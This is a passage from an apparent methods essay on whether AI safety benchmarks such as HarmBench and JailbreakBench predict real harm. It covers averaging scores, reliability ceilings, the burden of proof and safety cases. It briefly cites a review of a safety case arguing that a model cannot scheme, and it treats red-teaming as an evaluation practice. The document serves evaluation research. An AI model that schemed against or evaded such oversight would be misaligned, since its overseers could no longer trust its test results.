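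A single benchmark can already be an average of this kind. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HarmBench, which includes requests to reproduce copyrighted text. A model's score on these items depends partly on how much text it has memorised, while its score on the rest depends mainly on how readily it refuses. Two developers' models could therefore score differently because of the mix of items, even if they were equally safe overall. The paper recommends reporting the behaviours separately.

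Li and Ni show that averaging can easily hide conflicting results in tests of knowledge and reasoning. They found 16 cases in which one model was clearly better than another when the prompt contained no worked examples, and clearly worse when it contained two. Averaging the two settings still produced a single winner in 15 of the 16. Under their method, a model wins only if the evidence favors it in both settings. Someone comparing safety benchmarks could use the same rule and report no overall winner when two relevant benchmarks clearly favor different models.

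Other ways of combining scores also build in a judgment about what matters. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for assessing models under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, describes both an average and a worst-case score. If a model scores 90, 90 and 30 on three versions of an item, the average is 70 and the worst case is 30. The worst-case score suits harms that a single failure can cause, but the lowest of several noisy scores tends to underestimate the model's true worst case.

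The same dashboard can combine a safety score with a capability score, treating a more capable model as riskier. If only safety counts, a model with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 60 ranks above one with scores of 60 and 20. If the user changes the weight so that both count equally, the formula gives them about 57 and 69 and the order reverses, even though the user has learned nothing new about either model.

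It is often better to choose a benchmark by its content and by how the harm would occur. A company worried about criminals using its model needs a judge that detects usable help. A company worried about distressed users needs one that detects bad advice in long conversations, even if no single reply breaks a rule. Khan and Hadfield-Menell offer some help with this choice. When they changed the prompts, JailbreakBench's scoring method, which requires specific harmful details, gave the most stable unsafe rates, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points, compared with about 14 for HarmEval's and StrongREJECT's. Part of the difference may arise because JailbreakBench labels few responses unsafe, which leaves less room for variation. Stability also does not establish that a method predicts harm.

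How much a score matters also depends on the type of content. Yu and colleagues point out that a 90% refusal rate for sexual content looks equivalent to a 90% refusal rate for violence and extremism on a benchmark, but the estimated rates of harmful responses in real use differ by about a factor of ten. They add that doubling the failure rate on extremism could much more than double the harm, because some harms spread through society.

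For most comparisons, it makes sense to report both scores separately and explain what each one measures. Averaging them is appropriate if there is good reason to think the benchmarks predict the same harm and neither has much stronger evidence behind it. If a harm would be severe or irreversible, each relevant score should have to meet its own minimum.

### A better benchmark or a better record?

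The remaining option is to collect better evidence. The table shows the effect of several improvements on the running example, where the true correlation is 0.50. The third column gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80% chance of finding that the benchmark predicts the record at all.

| | Expected correlation with the record | Models needed | Correlation with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
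| No change | 0.27 | 107 | 0.45 |
| Remove all noise from the benchmark | 0.30 | 85 | 0.50 |
| Raise the record's reliability to 0.64 | 0.36 | 59 | 0.45 |
| Do both | 0.40 | 47 | 0.50 |
| Change the benchmark's content so that its true correlation is 0.70 | 0.38 | 53 | 0.63 |

The last column assumes, as before, that the true part of the record is harm itself. On that assumption, a better record makes it easier to find out how accurate the benchmark's scores are, but doesn't make them more accurate. In the earlier comparison between benchmarks with true correlations of 0.70 and 0.30, the number of models needed for each benchmark falls from about 290 to 145 with the better record, but only to 225 if the benchmarks have no noise.

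Improving a benchmark's content raises its correlation with harm the most, but a developer can't tell which content is better without some way to check. It makes sense to first make the benchmark reasonably consistent, which takes few resources, then put more resources into the record of harm, and then use that record to improve the content.

Raising the record's reliability from 0.36 to 0.64 would take about 3.2 times as many recorded incidents of the same kind, if incidents occur independently. A company can find them by labelling more conversations, provided that false flags don't far outnumber real ones. Williams and colleagues could test forecasts in 20 categories because they had large samples of labelled traffic. Outsiders can't produce such a record, so access to outcome data may be the most useful thing a developer could contribute.

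It would also give benchmark designers feedback they lack. The five designers Li and colleagues interviewed often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One said it was generally unclear what followed from a good or bad score. Those in industry based their own safety decisions on attempts to break the model, user logs and user feedback, not on published benchmarks.

### Can a low ceiling excuse any benchmark?

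The strongest objection to this approach is that it can protect a useless benchmark from any evidence. Suppose a benchmark has a correlation of 0.10 with a harm record. Its developers reply that the record's reliability is only 0.018, so the ceiling is 0.12 and the benchmark has reached 83% of what is possible. They could make a similar reply to almost any positive correlation.

Psychologists have made this objection to their own field. LeBreton, Scherer and James (2015), in *Corrections for Criterion Reliability in Validity Generalization*, note that older studies found that tests could account for at most about 16% of the variation in job performance, while many recent ones report 16% to 36% for a single test. They argue that much of this gain comes from accepting very low reliabilities for the performance ratings and then correcting for them, and often has little to do with better science.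 Other psychologists defend such corrections, as the dispute over overcorrection in hiring research shows.

LeBreton and colleagues expose the problem by applying the correction to several tests at once, and the same check works for benchmarks. Suppose three uncorrelated benchmarks each have a correlation of 0.40 with a record. Together they explain 3 × 0.16, or 48%, of its variation. If the record's reliability were 0.36, only 36% of that variation would be real, and the corrected figure would be 48/36, or 133%, which is impossible. If there is enough data to make chance unlikely, either the reliability estimate is too low or the benchmarks share errors with the record. Strong results from other benchmarks can therefore count against a developer's claim that one benchmark has a very low ceiling.

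The objection is right about ceilings that people estimate after seeing the result. It is weaker against the ceiling itself, because a low ceiling never turns a failed test into a pass. If the record's reliability were 0.018, the record would contain almost no information about differences between models, so the benchmark would be untested and its developers could not cite the record in its favour.

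A low ceiling can credibly explain why a benchmark disagrees with the record of harm if researchers meet three conditions. They should estimate the ceiling before comparing the benchmark with the record, using separate data such as repeated labels or data from an earlier period. They should also report an interval for the ceiling and name a result that would count against the benchmark.

The last condition shows whether a study is worth running as a test. With 20 models and a ceiling of 0.54, only a correlation of about −0.30 or lower would make a poor benchmark (0.30) at least ten times as likely as a good one (0.70). A poor benchmark would produce such a result only about 3% of the time, so the study would be very unlikely to provide strong evidence against it. With 100 models, a correlation of 0.17 or lower would be enough, and a poor benchmark would produce that about 54% of the time,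 compared with about 1% for a good one. If researchers can't get enough models to make such a result likely for a poor benchmark, they should say in advance that the study can't reject the benchmark.

Williams and colleagues fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the outcomes, so the comparison was a fair test that their method could have failed, although they did not estimate a ceiling.

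### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof depends on the claim. A critic who says that a benchmark does not predict harm needs more evidence than a low correlation with a noisy record of harm. A developer who cites a score to justify a release is claiming that the score predicts harm, or at least that it would reveal a serious danger. The developer should have to support this claim, because it chose the evidence, usually has the best access to outcome data, and exposes other people to the risk if it is wrong. A low ceiling makes the claim harder to support, because the record can then offer little evidence for it.

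Some existing practices assign the burden this way. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes a growing focus on showing that a system is safe enough to release, for example through a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers state why they think each test result carries over to real use and where that reasoning no longer holds. It also recommends that reviewers start by trying to prove that the system is unsafe to deploy.

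In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply the same principle to the benchmarks themselves. They list 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and assume that each will happen unless the benchmark has safeguards against it. For example, they give unlimited test runs by developers a severity of 0.8 out of 1. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, restricts such runs, which cuts the assumed likelihood from 1 to 0.3 and the risk from 0.8 to 0.24. WinoGrande, an older reasoning benchmark, has no such restriction, so its risk stays at 0.8. All 26 benchmarks they scored had significant risks. The severities and reductions are expert judgments, but the starting assumption means that missing information counts against the benchmark.

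Developers do not always meet this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' safety policies partly on whether they prove that their safeguards are sufficient. One company scored 10% on this point because it acknowledged the need for proof but supplied none. It scored 0% for outside verification.

A strict version of the burden would require developers to show that a benchmark predicts harm across 290 models. No developer can do this, so the requirement would block every release that relied on benchmarks, including harmless ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt a more workable procedure from educational testing. Researchers state the conclusion they want to draw, list the conditions under which it would follow from the score, collect evidence for and against those conditions, and narrow the conclusion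 to fit the evidence.

A developer might want to conclude that a model is safe to release because it gave unsafe responses to only 2% of test prompts. This follows only if the prompts resembled real requests, the judge recognised the relevant harms, the model behaved the same way outside the test, and the remaining failures did little damage. If the developer has evidence only about the judge, it can say that the model usually refuses this kind of prompt but needs other grounds for the release.

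The amount of evidence required should depend on what the product does. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that a tool for one isolated task needs less testing than a chatbot that acts as a long-term personal adviser, and that companies can try out reversible safeguards while stronger evidence develops. A limited release with close monitoring can provide some of that evidence for common harms that the company can detect and stop. A harm that is catastrophic the first time it happens can't be studied this way, so the company needs evidence that does not depend on a record of past harm.
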